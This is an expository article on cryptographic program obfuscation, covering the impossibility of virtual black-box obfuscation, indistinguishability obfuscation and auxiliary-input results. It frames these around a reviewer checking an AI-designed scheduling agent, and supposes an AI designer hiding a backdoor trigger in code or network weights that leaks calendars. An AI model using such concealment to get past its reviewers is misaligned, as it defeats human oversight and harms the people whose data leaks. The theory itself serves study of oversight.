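# Program obfuscation theory and hiding a design's behavior from inspectors

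## What it means to hide a program from someone who has its code

Program obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it still does its job but nobody who has the code can understand it. Software companies use it to keep competitors from copying their work, and malware authors use it to get past virus scanners. Since about 2000, theoretical cryptographers have also tried to define "cannot understand" precisely and then prove which kinds of hiding are possible.

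The question matters in practice whenever one party writes a program and another has to approve it. Suppose a company asks an AI system to design an agent, and the design works in tests. A reviewer, either a person or another AI system, has the full specification and must accept or reject the design. Could the designer still have written the specification so that the reviewer can't work out from it how the agent will behave?

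An office might use an agent to schedule meetings. Its agent specification, meaning everything the designer submits to define it, consists of a page of prose, a 200-line controller and a large neural network. According to the prose, the agent reads requests, checks calendars, books rooms, and never shows one employee's private entries to another. The controller is ordinary code that fetches the calendars, passes each request to the network and carries out the bookings it returns. The network is a list of several billion numbers, called weights. A reviewer can read the prose in two minutes and the controller in an afternoon. The reviewer can also print any of the weights, but would learn very little from them.

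Code can be hard to understand even when nobody meant to hide anything. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the founding paper of the theory, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) joke that programs are unintelligible by nature and that programmers have to work to keep them readable. But code that people can't understand today may become understandable with better tools next year. Obfuscation theory requires a guarantee that no reader with a feasible amount of time could succeed.

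### Running a program and reading it

Someone with black-box access to a program can run it on chosen inputs and see the outputs. An employee who sends requests to the scheduler and looks at the bookings has this kind of access. White-box access means holding the full code or, for a neural network, all its weights. The reviewer has white-box access, which includes black-box access because anyone who holds the code can run it. The question is how much more the reviewer can learn by reading the code than by running it.

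Sometimes having a program's code adds nothing to what a tester can learn by running it. Hada (2000), in *Zero-Knowledge and Code Obfuscation*, gives the function $f_s(x) = x \oplus s$, which flips the bits of the input $x$ wherever a secret string $s$ has a 1. A tester who submits the all-zeros input gets $s$. An obfuscator cannot protect such a function, because its outputs already reveal the whole function. The interesting cases are functions that no tester can reconstruct from a feasible number of queries.

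Most of the theorems concern circuits. A circuit is a program for inputs of one fixed length, written as connected AND, OR and NOT gates. For example, "Ana is free AND Ben is free AND NOT room taken" is a circuit with three input bits. If we fix the length of a request and the number of steps the controller may take, the whole scheduler can be written as one very large circuit. This includes its network, because gates can multiply numbers of fixed length. Someone who holds ordinary code can count how many steps it takes on each input, so Barak and colleagues let the black-box tester of an ordinary program set a step limit and learn whether the program finished within it. Circuits don't need this provision because they do the same amount of work on every input, which leaves no timing differences to observe.

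### Feasible and infeasible

An algorithm is efficient if its running time stays below some fixed polynomial in the size of its input. Comparing every pair among $n$ calendars is efficient, since it takes about $n^2/2$ comparisons. Trying every subset of $n$ employees takes $2^n$ steps, which is inefficient and comes to more than a million billion steps when $n = 50$.

A less artificial example comes from Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow. Imagine having to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. To check a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups. To find one, nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups. (Strictly speaking, this search counts as efficient so long as the number 300 stays fixed, because $n$ users form fewer than $n^{300}$ such groups.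 It stops being efficient in the formal sense when the size of the group grows with the network. "Efficient" names a mathematical class, and an efficient procedure can still be far too slow for anyone to run.)

A probability $\mu(n)$ is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial, meaning that for every positive polynomial $p$ there is some $N$ such that $\mu(n) < 1/p(n)$ for all $n > N$. The chance of guessing a random $n$-bit password in one try, $2^{-n}$, is negligible, but $1/n^{100}$ is not. A billion random guesses at a 128-bit password have about a 3 in $10^{30}$ chance of succeeding.

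A one-way function $f$ is easy to compute and hard to invert. A login server can store $f(\text{password})$ instead of the password. The server checks an attempt by evaluating $f$ once, while a thief who copies the file has to invert $f$ to find a password that works.

A pseudorandom function is a keyed function whose outputs nobody can efficiently tell from random ones without the key. If the scheduler stamps each booking with a code computed from the booking's details and a secret key, an outsider can choose thousands of bookings and collect their codes, and the codes will still look random. As Hada points out, this guarantee holds only while the key stays unknown. If the outsider gets the stamping program, which contains the key, the key may leak. An obfuscator would solve this problem if one existed that could hide the key in code that everyone can read.

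Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Such a proof would also settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Fortnow's post of 3 December 2026 still describes that question as open. Particular candidates for one-way functions can also fail. Two days after that post, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the findings do not affect the US post-quantum standards. Theorems that assume only that one-way functions exist still apply after such findings, provided that some one-way function survives, but the findings matter a good deal to anyone who has built a product on one particular function.

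### What an obfuscator must keep and what it must hide

An obfuscator is a procedure $O$ that turns a program into another that computes the same function and is meant to be unreadable. Barak and colleagues split the definition for circuits into two requirements that have nothing to do with secrecy, which they call syntactic, and one that does. The syntactic requirements are:

- **Same function.** For every circuit $C$ and every input $x$, the circuit $O(C)$ gives the same output on $x$ as $C$ does.
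- **Polynomial growth.** There is a fixed polynomial $p$ such that $|O(C)| \le p(|C|)$ for every circuit $C$, where $|C|$ is the size of $C$.

The limit on growth rules out an obfuscator that prints a table of the program's output on every possible input. The table would conceal the code perfectly, since it contains only what a tester could see anyway, but for a scheduler that takes 1,000-bit requests it would have $2^{1000}$ rows, a number with 302 digits.

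A procedure that returns every circuit unchanged meets the first two requirements, so all the security has to come from the third, which specifies what must stay hidden and varies between theories. Under virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation, anything an efficient attacker can work out from the obfuscated code, an efficient algorithm can also work out from black-box access alone. Under indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), no efficient algorithm can tell apart the obfuscations of any two equal-sized circuits that compute the same function.

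If the scheduler's obfuscation achieved VBB, the reviewer who holds the specification could learn no more from it than an employee could learn by sending in requests. Under iO, the reviewer could not tell which of two equally large, identically behaving versions the designer had started from. Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator achieves VBB for all programs. Cryptographers have since shown how to achieve iO under assumptions that most of them find reasonable, but the known constructions are too slow to use in practice.

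### Where the idea came from

The idea is as old as public-key cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman were looking for an encryption procedure that a person could publish without revealing how to decrypt, but they had no convincing example. According to Barak and colleagues, Diffie and Hellman argued that one might exist because machine-language programs are so hard to understand. Someone could take an encryption program, add unneeded variables and statements to confuse the reader, and publish the result. They wrote that this would require a "one-way compiler", which turns an easily understood program into an incomprehensible one and which nobody can feasibly reverse.

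Public-key encryption soon arrived through number theory instead, and obfuscation remained a craft. Programmers shuffled and padded code by hand or with tools, sometimes for fun. Barak and colleagues reproduce the winner of a 1998 contest for obfuscated C code, a program that translates between ordinary text and Morse code but whose source looks like random characters. In the introductory *Obfuscation*, Vitalik (2026), a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, compares this tradition to the Caesar cipher and notes that its products get broken about as regularly.

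Satoshi Hada came to obfuscation from zero-knowledge protocols, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers define this secrecy with a simulator, an efficient algorithm that lacks the secret but must produce whatever an attacker could. Hada applied this definition to code. The attacker holds an obfuscated program for $f_s$, where $s$ is a random secret, while the simulator has only black-box access to $f_s$.

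Hada tried two definitions that failed. The first requires only that the simulator's output look like the attacker's. A simulator can satisfy this too easily by picking its own secret, obfuscating the resulting program and running the attacker on it. In the second, whoever compares the outputs also sees the real obfuscated program. This is too strict because an attacker can copy out the program it received, and no simulator can match that unless a tester can reconstruct the function from queries, as with $x \oplus s$. Hada settled for security against one particular attacker at a time, but showed that even then, nobody can securely obfuscate pseudorandom functions if zero-knowledge protocols of a certain kind exist.

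Barak and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2001, solved the copying problem differently. They allowed every efficient attacker but let it output only a single bit, the answer to some yes-or-no question about the program. They deliberately chose a requirement about as weak as a black-box standard can be, because an impossibility proof is stronger when it rules out a weaker standard. Their result also covers Hada's definitions. The same paper introduced iO, a weaker goal that the proof does not rule out.

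### Three things a reviewer may want to know

"Understanding" a program can mean knowing how it works, what secret it contains, or what it will do on inputs nobody has tried.

The software industry mostly wants to hide how a program works. In an example from Barak and colleagues, Alice discovers a fast way to factor large numbers and wants to sell Bob a program that uses it to break RSA encryption. Bob knows what the program does, but Alice doesn't want him to learn the factoring method from it.

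Cryptographers more often want to protect a secret, such as a key. In *Obfuscation (Part II)*, Vitalik (2026) describes the typical use as a package that lets its holder do only certain things with a key, and only in certain circumstances. The scheduler might carry a password for the calendar server this way for legitimate reasons.

A reviewer who must accept or reject the scheduler has most reason to worry about untried inputs, because on one of them it might mail the director's calendar to a stranger. A trigger is an input on which a program departs from its normal behavior, and a backdoor is a change that makes the program misbehave on a trigger and act normally elsewhere. Some practical obfuscation aims to keep analysts from learning how a program behaves on inputs they haven't tried. *Hardware assisted code obfuscation* (Schrittwieser, 2014) presents a scheme that diversifies the paths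 through a program, so that an analyst who has dissected a run on one input has learned nothing useful about runs on others.

A reviewer can have one of these kinds of knowledge without another. Suppose the controller contains a line that applies a one-way function to each request, compares the result with a stored value, and on a match forwards every calendar to an outside address. The reviewer fully understands the line but can't find the trigger, because that would require inverting the function. They still know enough to reject the design. If the designer instead builds the same comparison into the network's weights, the reviewer may never learn that a trigger exists. But if the controller discards every booking outside office hours, the reviewer can be sure that no request will produce a meeting at midnight, however little they understand of the network.

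Obfuscation concerns what reviewers with limited time can learn about a program's behavior on untried inputs. Computability theory does not settle this question. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide, for every program, any non-trivial property of the function that the program computes, even with unlimited running time. But for a circuit with $n$ input bits, a reviewer with unlimited time can settle any question about behavior by running all $2^n$ inputs.

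Barak and colleagues therefore looked for a version of Rice's theorem for algorithms with limited running time. A direct translation fails because some properties are easy to decide. For example, running a circuit once shows whether it outputs 0 on the all-zeros input. But that run needs only black-box access, which suggested the conjecture that any property of a circuit's function that can be decided efficiently from the code can also be decided efficiently with black-box access. If this were true, reading the code would never let a reviewer answer a question about behavior that was infeasible to answer by running the program. Barak and colleagues could not settle the conjecture, but, assuming one-way functions exist, they refuted a close variant in which the algorithm has to be right only on a restricted set of circuits. The refutation uses circuits with a property that anyone can compute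 quickly from any version of the code, however scrambled, but that no efficient tester with only black-box access can guess noticeably better than chance.

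## The proof that perfect hiding is impossible in general

The circuits that refute the variant of Rice's theorem come from a larger proof by Barak and colleagues that no obfuscator achieves VBB for every program. The proof relies on the fact that someone who holds a program's code, unlike someone who can only run it, can feed that code to another program as input.

### The formal requirement

Take an obfuscator $O$ that preserves every circuit's function and keeps growth polynomial. It achieves VBB if for every efficient attacker $A$ there exist an efficient simulator $S$ and a negligible function $\mu$ such that, for every circuit $C$,

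$$\bigl|\Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] - \Pr[S^{C}(1^{|C|}) = 1]\bigr| \le \mu(|C|).$$

In the first term, the attacker receives the obfuscated code and outputs 1 or 0. In the second, the superscript means that the simulator may query $C$ on inputs of its choice. The simulator also receives the string $1^{|C|}$, a row of $|C|$ ones that gives it the size of the circuit, but it doesn't receive any code. The probabilities average over any random choices that the attacker, the simulator and the obfuscator make.

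The order of "for every" and "there exist" matters. The simulator comes after the attacker, so each attacker can have its own simulator, which may even contain the attacker's whole program as a subroutine. But the simulator comes before the circuit, so each attacker's simulator has to work for all circuits and can't have a particular circuit's secrets built in. Nobody needs to know how to find this simulator, so long as it exists.

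The attacker's single bit can stand for the answer to any yes-or-no question, such as whether the scheduler ever sends a calendar outside the office. The simulator must output 1 as often as the attacker does, whether or not the answer is correct. If an attacker outputs 1 on 80% of the obfuscations of some circuit, the simulator must also output 1 with probability 80%, up to a negligible error.

Barak (2016), in *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*, illustrates what the definition permits with a program that contains its author's credit card number. If the program prints the number on input 0, every version of it will too, and the definition allows this because the simulator can also query 0. If the number appears only in a comment, no query reveals it, so the obfuscated code must not reveal it either.

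An attacker limited to one bit of output can't win simply by copying out the code, and cryptographers still use this limit. *Quantum Cryptomania with Classical Communication without One-Way Functions* (2026) adopts it for programs that recognize a single secret string, with quantum algorithms as the attacker and simulator.

The definition requires an obfuscator to work for every circuit. One that protects almost all circuits but fails on a single unusual family does not meet it, so Barak and colleagues needed only to construct a family that no obfuscator can protect.

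### Two programs and a trillion queries

They started with an easier case, in which the attacker holds two obfuscated programs and the simulator can query both. Choose two random strings $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of $k$ bits each and keep them secret. The first program reveals $\beta$ to anyone who supplies $\alpha$:

$$C_{\alpha,\beta}(x) = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } x = \alpha \\ 0^k & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

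The second takes another program $P$ as its input and checks whether $P$ does the same:

$$D_{\alpha,\beta}(P) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P(\alpha) = \beta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Matthew Green's blog post *Cryptographic obfuscation and ‘unhackable’ software* (2014) describes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as passwords. $C$ outputs $\beta$ when given $\alpha$, and $D$ tests whether a submitted program does the same.

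An attacker who has the code of both programs can run $D$ on $C$ and get 1. Obfuscation can't prevent this, because the obfuscated $C$ still turns $\alpha$ into $\beta$ and the obfuscated $D$ still performs its test. The attacker doesn't need to find $\alpha$ or $\beta$, or understand either program.

A simulator can send strings to $C$ and programs to $D$, but it can't send $C$ to $D$, because it doesn't have the code of $C$. Suppose the strings have 128 bits and the simulator makes $2^{40}$ queries, about 1.1 trillion, which would take 13 days at a million per second. A string sent to $C$ equals $\alpha$ with probability $2^{-128}$. A program sent to $D$ passes with the same probability, since whatever it outputs on $\alpha$ has to agree with a random 128-bit string. Until a query succeeds, every answer is zero, so the answers give no hint about what to try next. The chance that any of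 the queries succeeds is therefore at most

$$2^{40} \times 2^{-128} = 2^{-88},$$

or about 3 in $10^{27}$.

This does not yet break the definition, because the simulator may depend on the attacker, and an attacker that always outputs 1 is easy to imitate. Barak and colleagues therefore added a program $Z$ that outputs zeros on every input. If the attacker receives $Z$ in place of $C$, it runs $D$ on $Z$ and gets 0, unless $\beta$ is all zeros. To imitate the attacker, the simulator would have to output 1 almost always when it queries $C$ and $D$, and almost never when it queries $Z$ and $D$.

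| Programs | Probability that the attacker outputs 1 | Probability that the simulator outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $C$ and $D$ | 1 | some value $p$ |
| $Z$ and $D$ | $2^{-128}$ | within $2^{-88}$ of $p$ |

No value of $p$ is close to both 1 and 0, so in at least one of the rows the simulator's probability differs from the attacker's by almost one half. The definition allows only a negligible difference. These probabilities are averages over random $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but a simulator that fails on average also fails for some particular pair of strings, which is enough to violate the definition.

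For ordinary programs, $D$ needs a time limit because a submitted program might never stop. $D$ runs each program for a fixed polynomial number of steps and outputs 0 if it hasn't finished. The obfuscated $C$ always finishes in time because the definition for ordinary programs limits how much an obfuscator may slow a program down, a condition included only to keep obfuscated programs usable.

### Combining the two programs

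A VBB obfuscator has to protect only one program at a time, so the next step is to merge $C$ and $D$ into one. The merged program, written $C\#D$, takes an extra bit $b$ and passes the rest of its input to $C$ if $b = 0$ and to $D$ if $b = 1$. A tester learns nothing extra from the merger, because each query to $C\#D$ is just a query to $C$ or $D$. Someone who holds the obfuscated code can fix $b$ at 0 to get code for $C$ and at 1 to get code for $D$, then run the code for $D$ on the code for $C$. This completes the proof for ordinary programs, which accept inputs of any length.

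Circuits accept inputs of one fixed length, so the attack works only if $D$'s input is long enough to hold the obfuscated $C$. The designer can ensure this when the two circuits are separate, but not after they are merged. The attacker gets the first half of the merged circuit by fixing one bit of the whole obfuscated circuit, so that half is about as large as the whole. If $D$ accepts a million bits, the merged circuit has more than a million input wires, and describing either half takes more than a million bits. Making $D$'s input longer makes the halves larger too, so they never fit.

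Barak and colleagues solved this with a new version of $D$ that examines a circuit one gate at a time. They call the lemma that describes it the technical core of their results. The new $D$ contains a secret encryption key $K$ and offers three services:

1. Given a number $i$, it returns an encryption of the $i$-th bit of $\alpha$.
2. Given two encrypted bits and a type of gate, it decrypts the bits, applies the gate and returns an encryption of the result.
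3. Given $k$ encrypted bits, it decrypts them and returns $\alpha$ if they spell out $\beta$.

In symbols, the second service computes

$$\mathrm{Hom}_K(c, d, \odot) = \mathrm{Enc}_K\bigl(\mathrm{Dec}_K(c) \odot \mathrm{Dec}_K(d)\bigr),$$

where $\odot$ is the gate. This resembles fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without the key and which Craig Gentry first constructed in 2009. Barak and colleagues needed much less, since their $D$ has the key inside and does the computing on request.

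Suppose the attacker's first half has a million gates and the secret strings have 128 bits. The attacker calls the first service 128 times to collect the encrypted bits of $\alpha$. It then calls the second service once for each gate, a million times in all, to get an encryption of the first half's output on $\alpha$. One call to the third service then returns $\alpha$. All 1,000,129 queries are short, however large the circuit. Finally, the attacker runs the first half on $\alpha$ and outputs 1 if the result is not all zeros, which distinguishes $C$ from $Z$.

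A tester can also use the three services, but has no gates to send through them because queries to $C$ return only its outputs. A circuit the tester makes up turns $\alpha$ into $\beta$ with probability $2^{-128}$.

It remains to show that the encrypted bits don't leak $\alpha$. One suitable scheme encrypts a bit $b$ as

$$\mathrm{Enc}_K(b) = (r,\ f_K(r) \oplus b),$$

where $r$ is a fresh random string and $f_K$ is a pseudorandom function with a one-bit output. Without $K$, the second component looks like a coin flip. The second service might still cause trouble, since it decrypts whatever it receives. To rule this out, Barak and colleagues imagine replacing its answers, one after another, with encryptions of 0. If some replacement noticeably changed the tester's behavior, the tester could be turned into a method for distinguishing encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1, which would break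 the scheme. They then replace the encrypted bits of $\alpha$ in the same way. After that, the tester has nothing that depends on $\alpha$ and can only guess it.

(Circuits are deterministic, but the encryption needs random strings. $D$ generates them by applying a second pseudorandom function to each query.)

If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom functions, and therefore no obfuscator achieves VBB for all circuits. Barak and colleagues could drop the assumption that one-way functions exist for efficient obfuscators. If an efficient VBB obfuscator for all circuits existed, one could apply it to a circuit that outputs a secret bit $b$ on a secret input $\alpha$ and 0 everywhere else. The obfuscated code would be easy to produce, but recovering $b$ from it would be infeasible because no tester can find $b$ by queries. The obfuscator would therefore supply a one-way function, which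 contradicts the first result.

### Circuits that give up their source code

The proof yields more than a failed definition. Barak and colleagues used it to build what they call an unobfuscatable circuit ensemble, a way of drawing random circuits with these properties:

- **Easy to produce.** An efficient algorithm draws the circuits, and their size is polynomial in $k$.
- **Hard to learn from queries.** Each circuit $C$ has an associated string $\pi(C)$ that no efficient tester with black-box access to $C$ can distinguish from a random string.
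- **Easy to recover from code.** An efficient algorithm takes any circuit that computes the same function as $C$ and outputs $C$ itself, exactly as the designer wrote it.

To get such circuits, the proof adds a third part to $C\#D$. This part prints the code of $D$ and a random string $\gamma$ on input $\alpha$, and zeros on all other inputs. An attacker with any version of the circuit first recovers $\alpha$ as before. Running the first part on $\alpha$ then gives $\beta$, and running the third gives $D$ and $\gamma$, which is enough to write out the original circuit. This takes time roughly quadratic in the running time of the attacker's version. The string $\gamma$ serves as $\pi(C)$. It looks random to a tester, who can't find $\alpha$, so the tester can only guess at even its first bit, which the attacker knows with certainty.

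The recovery works on any circuit with the right function, however it was produced, so an obfuscator with unlimited computing time would fail just as an efficient one does. It would also fail if it had to protect only a non-negligible fraction of the ensemble, or had to hide only that first bit of $\gamma$ from one attacker known in advance. Barak and colleagues used the same ensemble to build secure signature and encryption schemes whose keys anyone can extract from the code.

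### Approximate copies, shallow circuits and trusted services

A designer might accept an obfuscated program that is occasionally wrong. Barak and colleagues considered obfuscators that produce a program which, on every input, agrees with the original with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ over the obfuscator's random choices. They required this on every input because agreement on most inputs is not always enough. A program that always outputs 0 agrees with a digital signature checker on nearly everything that people without the signing key can send it, but it can't replace the checker.

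The attack as described can fail against such an obfuscator. The attacker's calls to the gate service depend on the gates of the first half, so a malicious obfuscator could predict those calls and plant an error at one of them. Barak and colleagues changed the construction so that the attacker can send fresh random encryptions of the same bits. Each call then depends only on two bits and one of 16 gate types, which gives 64 combinations, so the probability of a wrong answer is at most $64\varepsilon$. The attacker recovers the original circuit with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon \cdot p(k)$ for some polynomial $p$.

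They left open whether an obfuscator could succeed if the obfuscated program had to be correct only on most inputs from some fixed distribution. In *On the Impossibility of Approximate Obfuscation and Applications to Resettable Cryptography*, Bitansky and Paneth constructed functions that resist this approximate obfuscation too, assuming that trapdoor permutations exist. These are one-way permutations that become easy to invert with a secret key.

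The impossibility result extends even to some simple classes of programs. Barak and colleagues showed that, if factoring is hard, unobfuscatable circuits exist among constant-depth threshold circuits. A threshold gate outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1, and constant depth means that the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows. The construction fits into this class because Naor and Reingold had already found pseudorandom functions there. Restricting obfuscation to weaker classes would exclude a lot of useful cryptography.

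Efficient VBB obfuscation becomes possible with a trusted party. Barak and colleagues describe an imaginary service that accepts a circuit, returns a random label, and later runs the circuit for anyone who presents the label with an input. The obfuscated program consists of only the label and one call to the service, so an attacker has no gates to examine. This is much like keeping the code on a server that everyone trusts. A public random function, which cryptographers use as an idealized hash function, is a weaker shared resource and is not enough. According to Canetti, Kalai and Paneth, if trapdoor permutations exist, some functions still resist VBB obfuscation even when the obfuscator and the programs can all query such a function.

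### Obfuscating circuits as quantum states

All these results concern obfuscators that output ordinary code. An obfuscator could instead output a quantum state and a public procedure, called an interpreter, that runs the state on a chosen input. This looked promising because measuring a quantum state generally reveals only part of the information needed to describe it. The original attack also needs to use the obfuscated program many times, and running a quantum state once might destroy it.

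*Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (Alagic, Brakerski and colleagues, 2020) proves that no quantum obfuscator achieves virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation for all classical circuits of polynomial size, assuming quantum computers can't efficiently solve the learning with errors (LWE) problem. The LWE problem is to recover a secret list of numbers from linear equations, in modular arithmetic, whose results contain small random errors. The result holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited time to prepare its quantum state, and even if there are some non-negligible errors in correctness and security.

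The attacker can reuse the state because the circuits are classical and deterministic, so running the interpreter on an ordinary input almost certainly produces one definite string. The attacker copies that string and runs the interpreter backwards, which restores the state nearly perfectly. By repeating this, the attacker obtains an encryption of $\alpha$, a public key, and a small program that checks whether an encrypted string decrypts to $\beta$.

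The attacker then needs to run the hidden circuit on the encrypted $\alpha$. A service that evaluates AND and OR gates would not help, because the interpreter is a quantum procedure. But by 2020 cryptographers could build quantum fully homomorphic encryption from LWE, which lets the attacker do the encrypted computation alone, using the public key. This step may destroy the state, so the attacker leaves it until last and passes the result to the checking program.

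The checking program contains the decryption key, which it must hide from the attacker. Alagic and colleagues protect the program with an existing VBB obfuscator for a narrow class of functions, which apply some computation to an input and compare the result with a secret target. Their proof that VBB is impossible in general therefore relies on VBB being possible for this class. It also needs a stronger assumption than the classical theorem, which needs none for efficient obfuscators. In return, the circuits no longer need a built-in gate service, though they still call the circuits somewhat contrived.

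### What the theorem means for ordinary programs

The theorem shows only that some specially built programs can't be hidden, namely ones that help whoever holds them test a piece of code against a secret they contain. Some readers wrongly concluded that obfuscation is hopeless. The scheduler described earlier, whose controller applies a one-way function to each request and compares the result with a stored value, doesn't help an attacker run such a test, and the theorem doesn't help a reviewer find its trigger.

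In the 2001 version of their paper, Barak and colleagues called the black-box approach to obfuscators "inherently flawed", but by 2010 they applied the phrase only to general-purpose obfuscators. Vitalik Buterin credits the 2001 result with pushing cryptographers toward indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), according to Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin calls obfuscation the final boss of cryptography*.

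Other readers have instead treated the theorem as a curiosity. *Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation* (2024) describes the counterexamples as functions designed to reveal their internal state through inputs and outputs, and argues that practical programs are unlikely to do so. The description is a little misleading, because a tester who only sends inputs, without access to the code, learns nothing. The program reveals its secret when someone feeds it material taken from its own code. Still, no normal payroll program or meeting scheduler contains an encrypted copy of its own password and a service for computing on it.

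Barak and colleagues concede that their counterexample is "somewhat contrived", but argue that it is about as simple as a pseudorandom function, so any limit on computing power strict enough to exclude it would also exclude many useful cryptographic programs. This is a good argument against trying to avoid the theorem by obfuscating only simple circuits, but it does not show that any particular useful program cannot be obfuscated. They suggest that restricting the form or function of programs may work better than restricting their complexity.

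In an informal essay on the theorem, Barak gives a further reason to take it seriously. He imagines a "hopeful adder", code that usually returns the sum of two numbers. A programmer who tests it for hours without finding an error can reasonably expect it to work for normal users. Such testing is weak evidence that a security tool with no precise specification is safe, because attackers will look for the strange inputs that the tests missed. So an obfuscator's maker can't dismiss the counterexample as unrealistic without stating what the product does protect. Barak argues that this requires a new definition, one that the counterexample doesn't rule out but that still guarantees something useful.

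Later work made the contrived circuits look less exceptional. Bitansky and Paneth, in *Two papers on Obfuscation, Non-Black-Box Simulation, and Resettable Cryptography*, used unobfuscatable functions to build zero-knowledge protocols in which a cheating prover gains nothing by resetting the verifier. Other impossibility results cover more natural programs, in a setting where the attacker has extra information related to the program. Goldwasser and Kalai, in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input*, argue that most programs of interest are unlikely to be obfuscatable in this setting. Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014), in *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*, proved that if iO exists for all circuits, VBB fails in the same setting for every family of pseudorandom functions, even when the obfuscator has to protect only a randomly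 chosen member of the family.

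## Which functions resist hiding and which can be hidden

The impossibility theorem rules out an obfuscator that protects every program, but it does not determine whether a particular program can be obfuscated. Cryptographers have since answered that question for several classes of functions. A class resists hiding if the code always leaks something that no tester could learn from queries. The leak may be a key, the source code or a fact of no practical interest. It does not necessarily show how the program behaves on untested inputs, which is usually what a reviewer wants to know.

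### Functions that a tester can reconstruct

Suppose a program follows a linear rule on $n$ bits, which means that it XORs some of the input bits together and perhaps flips the result:

$$f(x) = a_1x_1 \oplus a_2x_2 \oplus \dots \oplus a_nx_n \oplus b.$$

A tester who knows the rule has this form can find all the unknown bits with $n + 1$ queries. The rule returns $b$ on the all-zeros input and $a_i \oplus b$ on the input with a single 1 in position $i$. Here are the queries for one rule on four bits.

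| Input | Output | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 1 | $b = 1$ |
| 1000 | 0 | $a_1 = 1$ |
| 0100 | 1 | $a_2 = 0$ |
| 0010 | 0 | $a_3 = 1$ |
| 0001 | 1 | $a_4 = 0$ |

The rule is $x_1 \oplus x_3 \oplus 1$, and the tester can now predict the other 11 outputs. For a rule of this form on 1,000-bit inputs, 1,001 queries determine all $2^{1000}$ outputs.

Barak and colleagues note that any class of functions a tester can learn exactly from queries can be obfuscated under even the strongest definitions. The obfuscator queries the program, reconstructs the function and writes it out in a standard form. A simulator with only black-box access can produce the same code and run the attacker on it. Rewriting the program this way removes the programmer's comments and methods but conceals none of its behavior.

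The tester has to know in advance that the rule is linear. A nonlinear program that follows the rule on every 1,000-bit input except one would almost certainly pass the same 1,001 queries, and its exceptional input can be very hard to find.

### Signature schemes that give away their keys

Barak and colleagues used their unobfuscatable circuits to build cryptographic schemes that are secure until someone publishes the code. For signatures, they start with any secure scheme, in which a secret key $SK$ produces a signature $S_{SK}(m)$ on a message $m$. They then draw an unobfuscatable circuit $C$, whose associated string $\pi(C)$ looks random to testers, and define a new signature with three parts:

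$$S'_{SK,C}(m) = \bigl(S_{SK}(m),\ C(m),\ SK \oplus \pi(C)\bigr).$$

Verifiers check only the first part of a signature. The third part is the signing key, encrypted by XORing it with $\pi(C)$. Someone who only has signatures can't decrypt it, because to them $\pi(C)$ is indistinguishable from random bits. But someone who has any version of the signing program can isolate the code that computes the second part, recover $C$ from it, compute $\pi(C)$ and decrypt the key.

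Much the same method gives an encryption scheme. The construction for pseudorandom functions starts with the unobfuscatable circuit itself, which outputs zeros on almost all inputs, and replaces those zeros with the values of another pseudorandom function. The result looks random to a tester, but anyone with the code can still recover its key.

These schemes show that obfuscating the encryption program cannot turn every private-key encryption scheme into a public-key one. They don't rule out public-key encryption. Some private-key schemes do have encryption programs that are safe to publish, since any public-key scheme can also serve as a private-key scheme. A scheme's security against testers therefore does not determine whether its code can be published. The theorem also doesn't show that any signature scheme in common use would leak its key.

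### Attackers with side information

The VBB definition assumes that an attacker has one obfuscated program and nothing else. Goldwasser and Kalai argue that real attackers nearly always know more. In their example, Alice wants her assistant Bob to decrypt only her messages about travel. She gives him an obfuscated program that contains her key, decrypts any message and shows the result only if it starts with "subject:travel". A month later she gives him a second program for messages about recruiting. Bob now has two programs that contain the same key, and a guarantee about each program alone doesn't cover an attacker who has both.

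Cryptographers call such extra information auxiliary input. The stricter definition gives the same auxiliary input $z$ to the attacker and the simulator, so the attacker's only advantage is having the code. Auxiliary input is dependent if it may be related to the particular program, as with Alice's two programs. It is independent if someone fixes it before choosing the program at random from its class. If Bob also gets a program from Carol, who has her own key, Carol's program is independent of Alice's.

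Goldwasser and Kalai proved, without unproven assumptions, that independent auxiliary input is enough to stop any obfuscator from hiding certain classes of "filter functions". A filter function processes a puzzle only for a user who also submits a correct solution. For example, a program might sign a sudoku only for someone who has solved it. The result applies when the puzzles are NP-complete, meaning at least as hard as every other kind whose solutions are easy to check, and the processing is a pseudorandom function or a secure form of encryption or signing.

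These results extend to other functions through a quantity called pseudo-entropy. A random string has min-entropy at least $p$ if no value occurs with probability above $2^{-p}$. A class of functions has pseudo-entropy at least $p$ if there is a polynomial-length list of inputs on which no efficient tester can distinguish the real outputs from a random string with min-entropy $p$. The pseudo-entropy is super-polynomial if such a list exists for every polynomial $p$. Every family of pseudorandom functions has super-polynomial pseudo-entropy, and so do secure encryption and signature schemes that generate their random choices with a secret pseudorandom function.

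Suppose a pseudorandom function with one-bit outputs has an obfuscated program of 500,000 bits. To a tester who can only query the function, its outputs on a list of a million inputs look like a million coin flips. Anyone who holds the program has a description of those outputs that is half their length. The tester can't produce a description that short. Fewer than $2^{500{,}001}$ programs are short enough, so they can account for less than a $2^{-499{,}999}$ fraction of the million-bit strings, and real coin flips would almost never have such a description. A tester who regularly found one for the function's outputs could therefore tell them apart from coin flips, which pseudorandomness rules out.

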